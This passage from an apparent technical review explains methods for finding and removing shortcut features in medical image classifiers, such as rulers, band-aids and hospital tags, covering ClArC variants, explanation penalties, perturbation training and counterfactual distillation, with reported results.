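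The first neuron alone is a poor ruler detector, because the patient's skin tone can also raise its value. Subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the skin tone and leaves exactly 1 with a ruler and 0 without. A classifier will therefore learn weights in the direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the true ruler direction. The difference between the group means gives the true direction, (1, 0), as long as the average skin tone is the same in both groups.

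Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues use the term "distractors" for unrelated influences such as skin tone. They prove that when a distractor affects several neurons together, training two common types of linear classifier favours a direction tilted away from the concept's. Classifier weights also depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying a neuron's values by a thousand divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by a thousand, but multiplies its entry in the difference of means by a thousand.

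Dreyer and colleagues added artefacts to images and recorded how the activations moved. They compared this movement with each computed direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In one network, the covariance directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average movement, while the classifier directions were below 0.6.

The match is weaker for individual images. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) examined light reflections in skin photographs. The covariance direction had an average similarity to the movement in each image of 0.47 when computed from ordinary dataset images and 0.62 when computed from pairs of images that differed only in the reflection. The classifier direction scored 0.33 and 0.34, respectively.

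Matched pairs probably help because the covariance method works only if distractors are unrelated to the artefact. If rulers appear mostly beside melanomas, the difference of means will also contain part of the difference between melanomas and harmless moles. Removing that direction could remove evidence of cancer. Matched pairs avoid this problem, but making them requires inserting the artefact realistically.

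### Projecting the direction out

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced a family of corrections called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.) One member of the family, Projective ClArC or P-ClArC, changes the activations each time the network is used:

a′ = a − v × (v · (a − z))

Here v is the artefact's concept direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the mean activation of images without the artefact. The product v · (a − z) measures how far an image's activation a lies from z along v. Subtracting that amount along v moves the activation back to z in this one direction, and the later layers compute the diagnosis from the result. P-ClArC needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to a trained network.

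In the two-neuron example, let the average skin tone be zero, so that z is (0, 0). Projecting out the true direction turns both (1 + s, s) and (s, s) into (0, s), so the ruler no longer has any effect. Projecting out the classifier's direction turns the ruler image into (s + 0.5, s + 0.5). These are the activations of a clean image with skin tone s + 0.5, so the ruler can still change the diagnosis.

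In this example, projecting along even the true direction also changes a clean image's activations from (s, s) to (0, s), so the first neuron no longer carries any information about skin tone. P-ClArC avoids this only if clean images do not vary along the artefact direction, which requires the network to represent every other concept at right angles to it. Bareeva and colleagues found considerable variation along this direction among 500 randomly chosen clean images. Photographs with pale skin or white patches scored high on the reflection direction, although they contained no reflection. Projection can therefore cause collateral damage by removing valid features that the network represents together with the artefact.

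### Penalising sensitivity along the direction

Dreyer and colleagues proposed Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, which carries the idea of RRR over to the internal layers. It fine-tunes the network, meaning that it continues the training of an existing model, with this loss:

loss = −log(probability of the correct label) + λ × (gradient · h)²

The gradient here measures how the output changes with each activation in the chosen layer, instead of with each pixel. Its product with h is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along the artefact direction. The penalty is zero when a small step in that direction leaves the output unchanged.

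During fine-tuning, Dreyer and colleagues freeze the chosen layer and all the layers before it. If these layers kept learning, the direction that represents the ruler might change, and the penalty would then act on the wrong direction.

Suppose the later layers in the two-neuron example compute w₁ times the first activation plus w₂ times the second. With the true direction, the penalty is w₁², which is zero only when the network stops using the first neuron. The network can still get skin tone from the second neuron, and training on the ordinary loss will make it do so if skin tone helps the diagnosis. This is an advantage over projection, which removes information without letting the later layers adapt.

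With the classifier's direction, the penalty is (w₁ − w₂)². This is zero whenever the two weights are equal, yet a ruler still changes the output by w₁. A developer who looked only at the penalty would conclude that the correction had worked. Consistent with this, Dreyer and colleagues corrected one network with each type of direction and found that covariance directions gave the highest accuracy on images with planted artefacts.

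RR-ClArC can also correct a network for a single class. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to pictures of a fish, the tench, in a collection of everyday photographs. Penalising only the tench output taught the network to ignore timestamps for that class, and it could still use digits to recognise a digital clock. P-ClArC cannot correct one class alone, because it changes the activations before the network has computed any class. In one network, RR-ClArC lengthened training by only about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR.

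Like RRR, RR-ClArC measures the gradient only at the training images, so the model's output could still change with larger steps along the concept direction or when the artefact appears in unfamiliar images.

### Correcting only when the artefact is present

Bareeva and colleagues reduce the collateral damage of P-ClArC by applying it only to some images. Their reactive version first runs the network normally. If the image meets a certain condition, the later layers run again on corrected activations. Otherwise the original answer stands. In the two-neuron example, a clean image would keep its activations of (s, s).

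They propose five possible conditions:

- The network has predicted a class that the artefact is associated with.
- A small classifier detects the artefact in the activations.
- An attribution method indicates that the artefact influenced this prediction.
- The explanation belongs to a group that an expert has already judged to be faulty.
- An expert looks at the explanation and decides.

Their experiments tested the first two conditions and a combination of both. In the skin images, band-aids accompany melanocytic naevi (ordinary moles). The combined version suppresses the band-aid direction only if the network predicts a naevus and detects a band-aid. This targets the dangerous case in which a band-aid makes a melanoma look harmless. On clean skin images, the combined version stayed within one percentage point of the uncorrected networks' accuracy, but ordinary P-ClArC did not.

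If the detector misses a faint artefact, the network makes the same mistake it would make without correction. Even when the detector correctly finds an artefact, projection can still remove valid features from that image, so the reactive version protects patients without a band-aid better than patients with one. Bareeva and colleagues also found that suppressing one direction does not always remove the artefact's influence.

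### The Reveal to Revise cycle

All these corrections require someone to know that the artefact exists. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) both finds and removes artefacts, in a cycle of four steps: find the shortcut, model it, revise the network and test it again. Pahde and colleagues (2025) extended the first two steps so that software does more of the labelling.

The search for a shortcut starts with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that works backwards from the output and divides the score among the neurons of each layer and finally among the pixels. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes these explanations for many images and groups similar explanations. A small group far from the rest may contain images that the network classifies for an unusual reason. An early version of SpRAy revealed that a network recognised horses by a photographer's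 watermark.

SpRAy can group images by their pixel heatmaps, but this works only if the artefact tends to appear in the same place. Grouping them by the relevance of internal neurons avoids that restriction. Developers search within one diagnosis at a time, since the groups might otherwise just reflect the different diagnoses.

A second kind of search looks for neurons, instead of images, that the network uses differently from the rest. The expert then views the image regions that matter most to those neurons. A third method, PCX, divides the explanations for a diagnosis into a few typical strategies, each with example images. This can expose a shortcut that is too common to stand out.

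With every method, an expert must decide whether the unusual behaviour is a shortcut or a valid response to a rare sign of disease, because the software cannot distinguish the two.

To model the artefact, the software computes a concept direction, using the suspicious images as the first labelled examples. It then gives every image a bias score, h · a, which is high when the image's activations lie far along that direction. The expert inspects the highest-scoring images that have no artefact label and says whether each one contains the artefact. The software recomputes the direction from the improved labels, and the process repeats until the labels stop changing. Pahde and colleagues use a classifier's weights as the direction for this ranking, because a direction that cancels distractors detects an artefact better, even if it is worse for removing it.

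Developers can also use the direction to locate the artefact. Applying LRP to the bias score instead of the diagnosis produces a heatmap of the artefact, and keeping only the bright part of the heatmap gives a mask. Developers can use the mask for RRR, or to cut out the artefact and paste it onto clean images for testing.

Domain experts decide which concepts the network should unlearn, and the developer applies RRR or one of the ClArC methods. The developer then tests the network again, measuring clean accuracy, biased accuracy and the share of the attribution map that falls on the artefact. A further measure, TCAV, is the share of artefact images for which a small step along the artefact's concept direction raises the score of a given class. A value near 0.5 means that the artefact has no consistent influence on that score.

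The researchers in the 2023 study ran the cycle three times on one skin network, correcting skin markings, then band-aids, then rulers. They used RRR with automatically generated masks and kept each earlier penalty in place so that the network would not relearn an old shortcut. Over the three rounds, the share of relevance on band-aids fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, and the share on rulers fell from 24.2% to 8.5%. The share on skin markings fell less, from 18.4% to 14.6%, and rose slightly in the last round. Lower relevance does not by itself show that the diagnoses improved.

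### What the searches found and missed

The 2023 study also found a shortcut in the hand X-rays. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, which makes the letter look larger beside a small child's hand, so a network can estimate age from the letter's size. The researchers discovered this by viewing what individual neurons responded to, whereas SpRAy produced no group for it.

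In the 2025 study, Pahde and colleagues tried the searches on skin photographs, endoscopy images of the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). Some of the artefacts were real. Pacemakers, for instance, are more common in X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and insertion tubes appear mainly in endoscopy images without disease. The researchers planted others, such as extra brightness in 10% of the X-rays showing enlarged hearts. They also added a constant signal to the first second of one ECG lead in half the recordings from patients with thickened heart muscle. The table gives results for convolutional networks, the older of the two types they tested. A dash means they reported no result.

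| Artefact | Grouping images (SpRAy) | Grouping neurons | Typical strategies (PCX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Found from internal neurons, missed from pixel heatmaps | Found | – |
| Band-aid | Found | Found | – |
| Pacemaker | Found | Found | Not clearly found |
| Insertion tube | Formed a group, but not an unusual one | Found | Found |
| ECG noise | Formed a group, but not an unusual one | Found | Found |
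| Brightness | Found | Missed | Found |

At least one method found each artefact, but no method found all of them clearly. SpRAy did not single out the ECG noise as unusual because half the recordings for that diagnosis contained it. Brightness was hard to recognise from neurons because the image regions that activated them did not look like anything in particular. In a vision transformer, a newer type of network, PCX also failed to isolate a timestamp planted in the endoscopy images, although adding the timestamp to every test image cut accuracy from 93% to 42%.

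Once the artefact was known, ranking images by bias score usually worked well. The next table shows the average precision of these rankings. Average precision is 1 when every image with the artefact ranks above every image without it, and close to the proportion of images with the artefact when the ranking is random. The directions come from the tenth convolutional layer of VGG16, the third block of ResNet50 and the last layer of the vision transformer.

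| Artefact | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Ruler | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Pacemaker | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Timestamp | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The choice of layer mattered a lot for pacemakers. In VGG16, average precision was only 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer. Directions usually scored higher than the best single neuron, but one neuron in the last block of ResNet50 reached 0.95 for pacemakers, higher than any direction. Some apparent errors were mistakes in the original labels, where high-scoring images from the supposedly clean sets contained a ruler or a pacemaker that annotators had overlooked.

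Locating the artefact was less reliable. For the timestamp, the best automatic masks had an IoU of 0.68 with the true outline. For a black circle planted around skin lesions to imitate the view through a microscope, the IoU never exceeded 0.16, because the networks responded only to the circle's edge. A mask with a low IoU can still be useful, since the edge is the part the network relies on. RRR worked about as well with automatic masks as with exact ones on VGG16, but somewhat worse on ResNet50.

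These tests probably overstate how easily a hospital would find an unknown shortcut. The researchers could recognise the artefacts in the plots because they had planted some themselves and others were already well known. They did not report how many shortcuts the searches missed or how often an expert would investigate a harmless group. The searches also picked out neurons that responded to a bluish tint in melanoma images and to red skin in images of moles, and an expert would have to determine whether these colours came from the camera or the patient.

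Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy with little data and very few images that went against the usual pairing of artefact and diagnosis. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both require knowing which images contain the artefact, so in such cases they still depend on manual labelling, which Delzer and Bender say is often infeasible.

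## The case for correcting behaviour on altered images

RRR penalises the classifier's explanation at the pixels, while RR-ClArC penalises it in an internal layer. Both rely on this improving the diagnoses. A third group of researchers doubts that it will. They instead change the image, for instance by erasing a ruler or enlarging a cell, and train the classifier to give the right answer for the changed image.

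### The sceptics' argument

A developer wants the diagnosis to stay the same whether or not the image contains a tag, so the correction has to change the classifier's outputs. An attribution map is only indirect evidence about those outputs, and its agreement with an expert's mask can mislead.

A heatmap that agrees with the mask does not prove that the network's reasoning is valid, because a shortcut can lie inside the mask. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, warn that discouraging a network from using pixels outside a mask does not guarantee that it ignores misleading features inside the mask. A heatmap shows where the network responds but not which feature it responds to, so a bright area over a mole could reflect the mole's irregular border or the camera's exposure.

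*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a toxicity test that requires counting follicles in rat ovaries. A primordial follicle has one layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, and a growing follicle has more. A network distinguished the two accurately, but its heatmaps did not show the expected focus on the cell layers, and the researchers could not tell from the heatmaps what the network was using instead.

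They then trained a classifier on cropped images of the follicles and generated counterfactual images, which are altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the software made it bigger without adding a cell layer. Growing follicles are usually larger, so the classifier had learned to use size as a shortcut. Even a perfect outline of the follicle would not remove this shortcut, because it would still show the follicle's size.

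A model's reasoning can also be valid when its explanation disagrees with the mask. Suppose a model adds five times the brightness of one background pixel to its score and subtracts five times the brightness of the pixel beside it. If the two pixels are equally bright in every real image, their effects always cancel. A gradient map would highlight both pixels, although the background never affects a diagnosis. An expert's mask may also leave out valid signs of the disease. Consistent with both points, Viviano and colleagues found no reliable link on real X-rays between better agreement with masks and better accuracy.

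The sceptics conclude that developers should test and train a classifier on how its output changes when they alter the image. This approach relies on the altered images instead of the explanation, so those images must be realistic and correctly labelled.

### How a gradient penalty can miss a shortcut

A hypothetical network shows how a model can satisfy a gradient penalty and still depend on a tag. Let x be 1 if the tag is present and 0 if not. One neuron inside the network outputs

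s = sigmoid(20(x − 0.5))

where the sigmoid is the logistic function. Without the tag, s is about 0.00005, and with it, about 0.99995. The gradient of s is 20 × s × (1 − s), which is about 0.0009 at both values. Switching the tag therefore moves s from almost 0 to almost 1, although the gradient is close to zero on every image that the network will see.

Suppose the network adds 4s − 2 to its evidence from the lungs and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. For a patient whose lungs give no evidence either way, the tag raises the probability of disease from 12% to 88%. The RRR penalty for this patient is only about 0.000008, with or without the tag.

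Making the neuron's response steeper lowers the gradient at both values of x but increases the effect of the tag:

| Steepness (20 in the formula above) | Gradient at x = 0 and x = 1 | Change in s when the tag is switched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |

Training could therefore reduce the penalty by making the network depend more on the tag. R4, which penalises the largest gradient within a small range, would detect this only if the range were wide enough. The gradient reaches 5 halfway between the two values, but a search that changes x by at most 0.1 would find no gradient above 0.007.

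### Masks as directions in which the output must not change

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, keep the expert's masks but use them differently. They treat the marked pixels as directions in which the image may change without changing the answer. For one image, the loss is:

loss = −log(probability of the correct label) + α × (largest −log(probability of the correct label) after changing marked pixels)

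No marked pixel may change by more than a limit κ, and α sets how much the second term counts. Suppose the hypothetical network receives a tagged image of a diseased patient whose lungs add 1 to the score. The total is 3, so the probability of disease is 0.95 and the ordinary loss is 0.05. If κ is 1, the allowed changes include erasing the tag, which lowers the total to −1 and the probability to 0.27. The loss on the altered image is 1.31, which reveals the dependence on the tag despite the flat gradient. Training can reduce this loss by giving s less weight.

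Checking every allowed change is impossible, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations. The simplest adds random noise to the marked pixels and averages the loss. The second takes seven gradient steps to search for the most damaging change, but it can miss the true worst case. The third, interval bound propagation, works layer by layer to calculate a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value under any allowed change. It then trains the network on the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others, but it works poorly on large networks.

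### Why this needs less smoothing

A steep response like the neuron's needs large weights, so developers can discourage it by penalising large weights more heavily. The network's output then changes more gradually. But the penalty applies to all the weights, so it can also weaken the network's response to signs of disease.

Heo and colleagues analyse this trade-off with two inputs, a valid feature and a shortcut. They replace the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a curve to data and whose flexibility is easy to describe. Its length scale is roughly the distance over which the curve can change a lot. The quantity r is the expected value of 1/(length scale)², so a small r means a smooth curve.

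Their first theorem assumes that the gradient along the shortcut is exactly zero at every training example. It still gives a lower bound, proportional to δ × r, on how much the output changes when the shortcut shifts by δ. A developer who wants the output to ignore the shortcut must therefore make r very small.

The second theorem covers training on altered images:

change in output ≤ 2 × C × r × d × f

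Here d is the largest distance along the shortcut between any possible input and the nearest training example, and f is the largest output. C is the largest distance along the shortcut between any possible input and the nearest input on which the trained model has a low loss. If training succeeds for every value of the shortcut, C is zero and the output cannot change, however flexible the curve is.

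The theorems do not apply directly to deep networks, but a small network with two inputs behaved as they suggest. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes was insensitive to the shortcut at each training example but curved between examples. Adding a strong weight penalty straightened it. Training with intervals produced a nearly straight boundary without any weight penalty.

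### Results on digits, plants and skin

The table shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. This version of the decoy digits is harder than the original because the decoy fills half of each image.

| Training method | Decoy digits | Plant images | ISIC skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| RRR | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
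| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Search for worst change | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Intervals | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| Search and RRR | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| Intervals and RRR | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

Searching for the worst change clearly beat RRR on the plant images. Its lead on the skin images is less certain, because RRR's worst-group accuracy there had a standard deviation of about seven points over three runs.

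Correction lowered accuracy on cancers in the skin images, which the averages do not show. Combining the search with RRR raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. With RRR alone, accuracy on cancers fell further, to 63.2%. No cancer in this dataset has a coloured patch, so the uncorrected network could treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer. Some of its success on cancers probably came from that shortcut, but a clinic using the corrected network would still miss more cancers unless it lowered the threshold for calling a lesion malignant.

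Heo and colleagues also painted over the patches in benign images and tested the corrected networks on them. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after training with the search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% after training with intervals. Adding RRR to the intervals barely helped, as accuracy still fell from 99.6% to 82.5%. These results varied widely between runs, but they indicate that the patch still influenced the networks.

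### The reply from supporters of explanation penalties

Supporters of explanation penalties have a good reply, which is that training on altered images becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant pixels grows. Heo and colleagues themselves prove this for random noise in a simple case. Suppose each of D irrelevant features equals the correct answer, while one valid feature equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. A linear model trained with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the valid feature a weight of K/(K + D) and each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(K + D).

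With K = 10 and one irrelevant feature, the valid feature gets a weight of 0.91. With 990 irrelevant features, its weight falls to 0.01, and the irrelevant ones share the other 0.99. The noise differs from feature to feature, so when the model averages over many of them, the noise cancels and leaves an excellent shortcut. A tag or background in a medical image can cover thousands of pixels. Searching for the worst change avoids this averaging, but the search becomes harder with more pixels.

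The gradient penalty helps in this situation. On the decoy digits, adding it to the intervals raised worst-group accuracy from 47.6% to 95.0%. Heo and colleagues measured the networks' gradients to find out why. RRR alone made the gradients tiny in the decoy half, but it also shrank them in the half with the digit. Training with intervals alone preserved the response to the digit but didn't fully suppress the response to the decoy. The combination suppressed the response to the decoy while preserving the response to the digit.

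Supporters can also replace the gradient at a single point with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. In the hypothetical network, adding up the gradient of s from x = 0 to x = 1 gives 0.9999, the full effect of the tag. The flat-gradient example is therefore an objection to input gradients in particular.

However, penalising a more complete explanation did not work better. When Heo and colleagues penalised integrated gradients on the decoy digits, worst-group accuracy was 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for RRR. Adding the same penalty to the search for the worst change did help, raising worst-group accuracy from 51.4% to 62.1%.

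The combined methods also take longer to train. On the skin images, RRR took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, intervals with RRR 3.5 times, and the search with RRR 7 times. All of them still need masks, so none can correct the follicle network's reliance on size.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender and colleagues' 2023 study proposes a method that needs no masks. An expert looks at a counterfactual image beside the original and decides whether the feature that defines the disease has really changed. Counterfactual knowledge distillation then uses these decisions to retrain the classifier, which the researchers call the student:

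1. Software takes a training image and alters it until the student gives the other diagnosis. A generative model, which has learned what realistic images look like, guides the changes. Without it, the software could change the student's answer by adding noise that nobody can see.
2. A teacher, who may be a human expert, compares the two images. If the diagnosis really should change, the counterfactual is true. If it should not, the counterfactual is false.
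3. The software adds each false counterfactual to the training data with the original label. For example, an enlarged follicle that still has one cell layer keeps the label "primordial".
4. The developer retrains the student on the larger dataset and repeats the process.

The new examples break the link between size and label because the student now trains on large primordial follicles as well as small ones. The 2023 version also adds true counterfactuals, with their new labels. It alters each image until the student assigns the new diagnosis a probability of 0.8, because training on an image at the student's decision boundary would improve it little.

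The developer uses feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals from held-back images that the teacher accepts as true, to decide when to stop. Bender and colleagues planted a brightness shift in photographs of faces. As accuracy on images without this shortcut rose, feedback accuracy also rose, while ordinary accuracy on held-back images fell.

After three rounds of 100 counterfactuals each, the software began to remove granulosa cells when it turned growing follicles into primordial ones. This suggests that the classifier had started to use the right feature, but the researchers had no follicle images without the shortcut to test its accuracy on. In a second medical test, a network had to distinguish tissue associated with bowel cancer from harmless muscle, with stain strength as the shortcut. Correction improved accuracy on images where the stain was unrelated to the label. Bender and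 colleagues leave open whether the features the network used afterwards made medical sense.

### The 2025 comparison

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested the method on five datasets. One consists of synthetic squares and two of photographs of faces. The fourth, Camelyon, consists of microscope images in which the network must detect cancer cells, and the shortcut is the hospital each image came from. The fifth has 1,507 images of follicles, and sorting by size alone would classify 82% of them correctly.

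The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over the four combinations of label and shortcut. Group DRO and DFR are simpler remedies that give rare groups more weight in training.

| Dataset | No correction | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
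| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Counterfactual distillation did best on every dataset except Camelyon, where RR-ClArC scored 2.6 points higher. Counterfactual distillation also worked on the squares and smiling faces datasets when the shortcut matched the label in every training image. RR-ClArC and DFR cannot run in that case, because they need examples where the shortcut and label don't match.

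Bender and colleagues say the comparison put their method at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect labels for the shortcut. But their method had an advantage too, because in most experiments the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on additional data without the planted shortcut. A hospital with such data could train its classifier on them directly, as the 2023 study points out. The student improved even when the training data contained no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues suggest that it had unlearned other, unknown shortcuts, but it may also have learned general knowledge that the oracle had gained from its extra data.

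The 2025 study used a human teacher only for the squares, where human feedback improved the network less than the oracle's did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network's performance to chance, so the teacher's answers do affect the result. But distinguishing squares is much easier than judging whether an altered slide still shows cancer.

The method also depends heavily on the software that makes the counterfactuals. On Camelyon, accuracy reached 78.7% with the researchers' own generator. With three older generators it was 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%, no better than the uncorrected 55.3%. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to generators that tend to change small areas, do not converge, or produce too little variety.

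The gains were smaller for UNI, a pathology foundation model already trained on many slides. Correction raised its Camelyon accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2% when the researchers trained only a final layer, and from 67.9% to 70.6% when they trained the whole model.

### Removing coloured patches from skin images

Developers who already know the shortcut can also edit images directly. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) did this with the coloured patches in the ISIC images. They trained a network to fill gaps in a photograph with realistic skin, used it to paint over the patches in the training images, and retrained the classifier.

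They also pasted patches beside 361 cancers in the test set to see whether a patch would lead a classifier to label a cancer as harmless. Rieger and colleagues could not test this danger with the original images. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier got right.

| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, unaltered | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| The same cancers with a patch pasted in | 19.1 | 51.2 |
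| Benign lesions with a patch | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| The same benign lesions with the patch painted over | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Benign lesions that never had a patch | 53.7 | 58.6 |

Retraining nearly eliminated the errors caused by removing a patch, but pasting one in still made the classifier miss many more cancers. Painting skin over the same area had little effect, so the patch itself caused these errors, not the loss of whatever it covered. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches had become unfamiliar objects because the images used for retraining contained none.

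Removing a shortcut from the training data therefore does not teach a classifier to ignore it. Pasting patches onto cancers in the training set might have taught it to, but the study did not try this. Retraining also lowered accuracy on unaltered cancers by 4.7 percentage points while raising it on benign lesions without patches. The retrained classifier was more likely to label a lesion benign, so a different decision threshold might recover some of the missed cancers.

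### Adding diseases to chest X-rays

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers that use signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. A network trained to detect several conditions may learn that these often occur together, and raise its estimate for pneumonia because the X-ray shows an enlarged heart. The RoentMod program adds a disease to a real X-ray from a written instruction and is designed to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged.

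Two radiology readers examined 800 edited images and judged about 93% realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested disease was visible in 89–99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and small lung nodules, because the editor added them less reliably. An unrequested enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the images for most other diseases and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs.

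Cooke and colleagues then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and recorded how four existing models responded. All four gave higher probabilities for diseases the researchers had not added. In Ark+, a foundation model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these increases may be correct, because the editor sometimes added a second disease by accident.

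To correct the problem, the researchers trained a new network on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. Because an edited image might show diseases other than the one requested, they set the labels for those other diseases to the rates at which the readers had found them. The table compares the new network's AUC with that of an existing network trained only on real NIH images. CheXpert comes from a hospital in California and PadChest from one in Spain.

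| Disease | NIH | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.702 → 0.762 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.822 → 0.851 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | – | 0.784 → 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.565 → 0.578 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

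The gains were mostly smaller at the two outside hospitals, but only the result for lung masses in Spain got worse, and only slightly. These results are better evidence of a useful correction than a test at the training hospital alone, but they do not isolate the effect of removing shortcuts. The older network was trained with different settings, and RoentMod's image generator was trained on X-rays from a hospital in Boston, so the synthetic images also added information from outside the NIH. Ark+, which was trained on real images from many sources, did better than the corrected network on most diseases at the outside hospitals. For pneumonia in Spain, its AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.675 for the corrected network.

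When the researchers repeated the test with added diseases, the new network responded much less to most diseases that they had not added. But it tended to underestimate one disease when another was present. Each edit had added a single disease, so the network had apparently learned to treat one disease as evidence against the others. That could be dangerous for a patient with both heart failure and pneumonia. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several diseases to the same image or recalibrating the network during training, but have not yet tested either.

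## Does a better explanation mean better accuracy on new data?

Penalising a network's explanations helps patients only if a network that highlights the right part of an image also diagnoses new images better. Viviano and colleagues (2019, final version 2021) began with this assumption. They trained networks to ignore the irrelevant parts of an image, then measured the networks' AUC and the IoU between their attribution maps and the masks. If the assumption holds, AUC and IoU should rise together.

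### Three tasks in which the shortcut reverses

In a synthetic task, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. Every training image also had a box in a bottom corner, on the left if there was one cross and on the right if there were two. The researchers swapped the corners in the test images, so a network that relies on the box gets every answer wrong and has an AUC of 0. The masks covered the crosses.

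The other two tasks used real chest X-rays. In the hospital task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from the NIH and from PadChest, the Spanish collection. During training, 90% of the diseased patients came from PadChest, but in the test set 90% came from the NIH. A circular mask marked the edges of each image as irrelevant, because the two collections differ visibly there.

In the view task, the network had to detect pneumonia. The X-ray beam passed through some patients from front to back and others from back to front, which changes how the whole chest looks. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in testing 90% had the other. Boxes around the affected areas served as masks.

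The training sets were small, with 5,542 images for the hospital task and 2,696 for the view task. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, in different proportions. The study therefore tests whether a network stays accurate when a known shortcut reverses, but not whether it works at an unseen hospital.

### Five ways to use a mask

Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods that use masks:

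- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training image. The test images are unaltered.
- ActDiff shows the network both the full image and the shuffled one, and penalises the distance between the activations they produce in a late layer.
- An adversarial method trains a second network to tell from those activations whether the image was shuffled, and trains the classifier to prevent this.
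- GradMask penalises the gradient outside the mask, as RRR does, but uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.
- RRR uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities.

The ActDiff loss is:

loss = −log(probability of the correct label) + λ × distance(activations for the full image, activations for the shuffled image)

The added term is zero when shuffling the background does not change the activations. Shuffling destroys shapes but keeps the brightness values, so a difference in exposure between two hospitals would remain.

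GradMask avoids a weakness of RRR, which is that training can lower the penalty just by making the model less certain. In the earlier model with a lung measurement and a tag, the gradient of the score difference with respect to the tag is w₂ at every probability, so making the model less certain does not by itself lower GradMask's penalty.

To calculate the IoU, the researchers kept as many of the brightest pixels in each attribution map as the mask contained. A random map would score about 0.33 against a mask that covers half the image, but only 0.05 against one that covers a tenth. IoU values are therefore comparable within a task but not between tasks.

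### What happened when the shortcut reversed

On the synthetic task, the ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUC of 0. Masked training, ActDiff and the adversarial method all learned to count the crosses. GradMask and RRR stopped the network from relying on the box, but their training was unstable and neither reached the best scores. Networks with a higher IoU tended to have a higher AUC.

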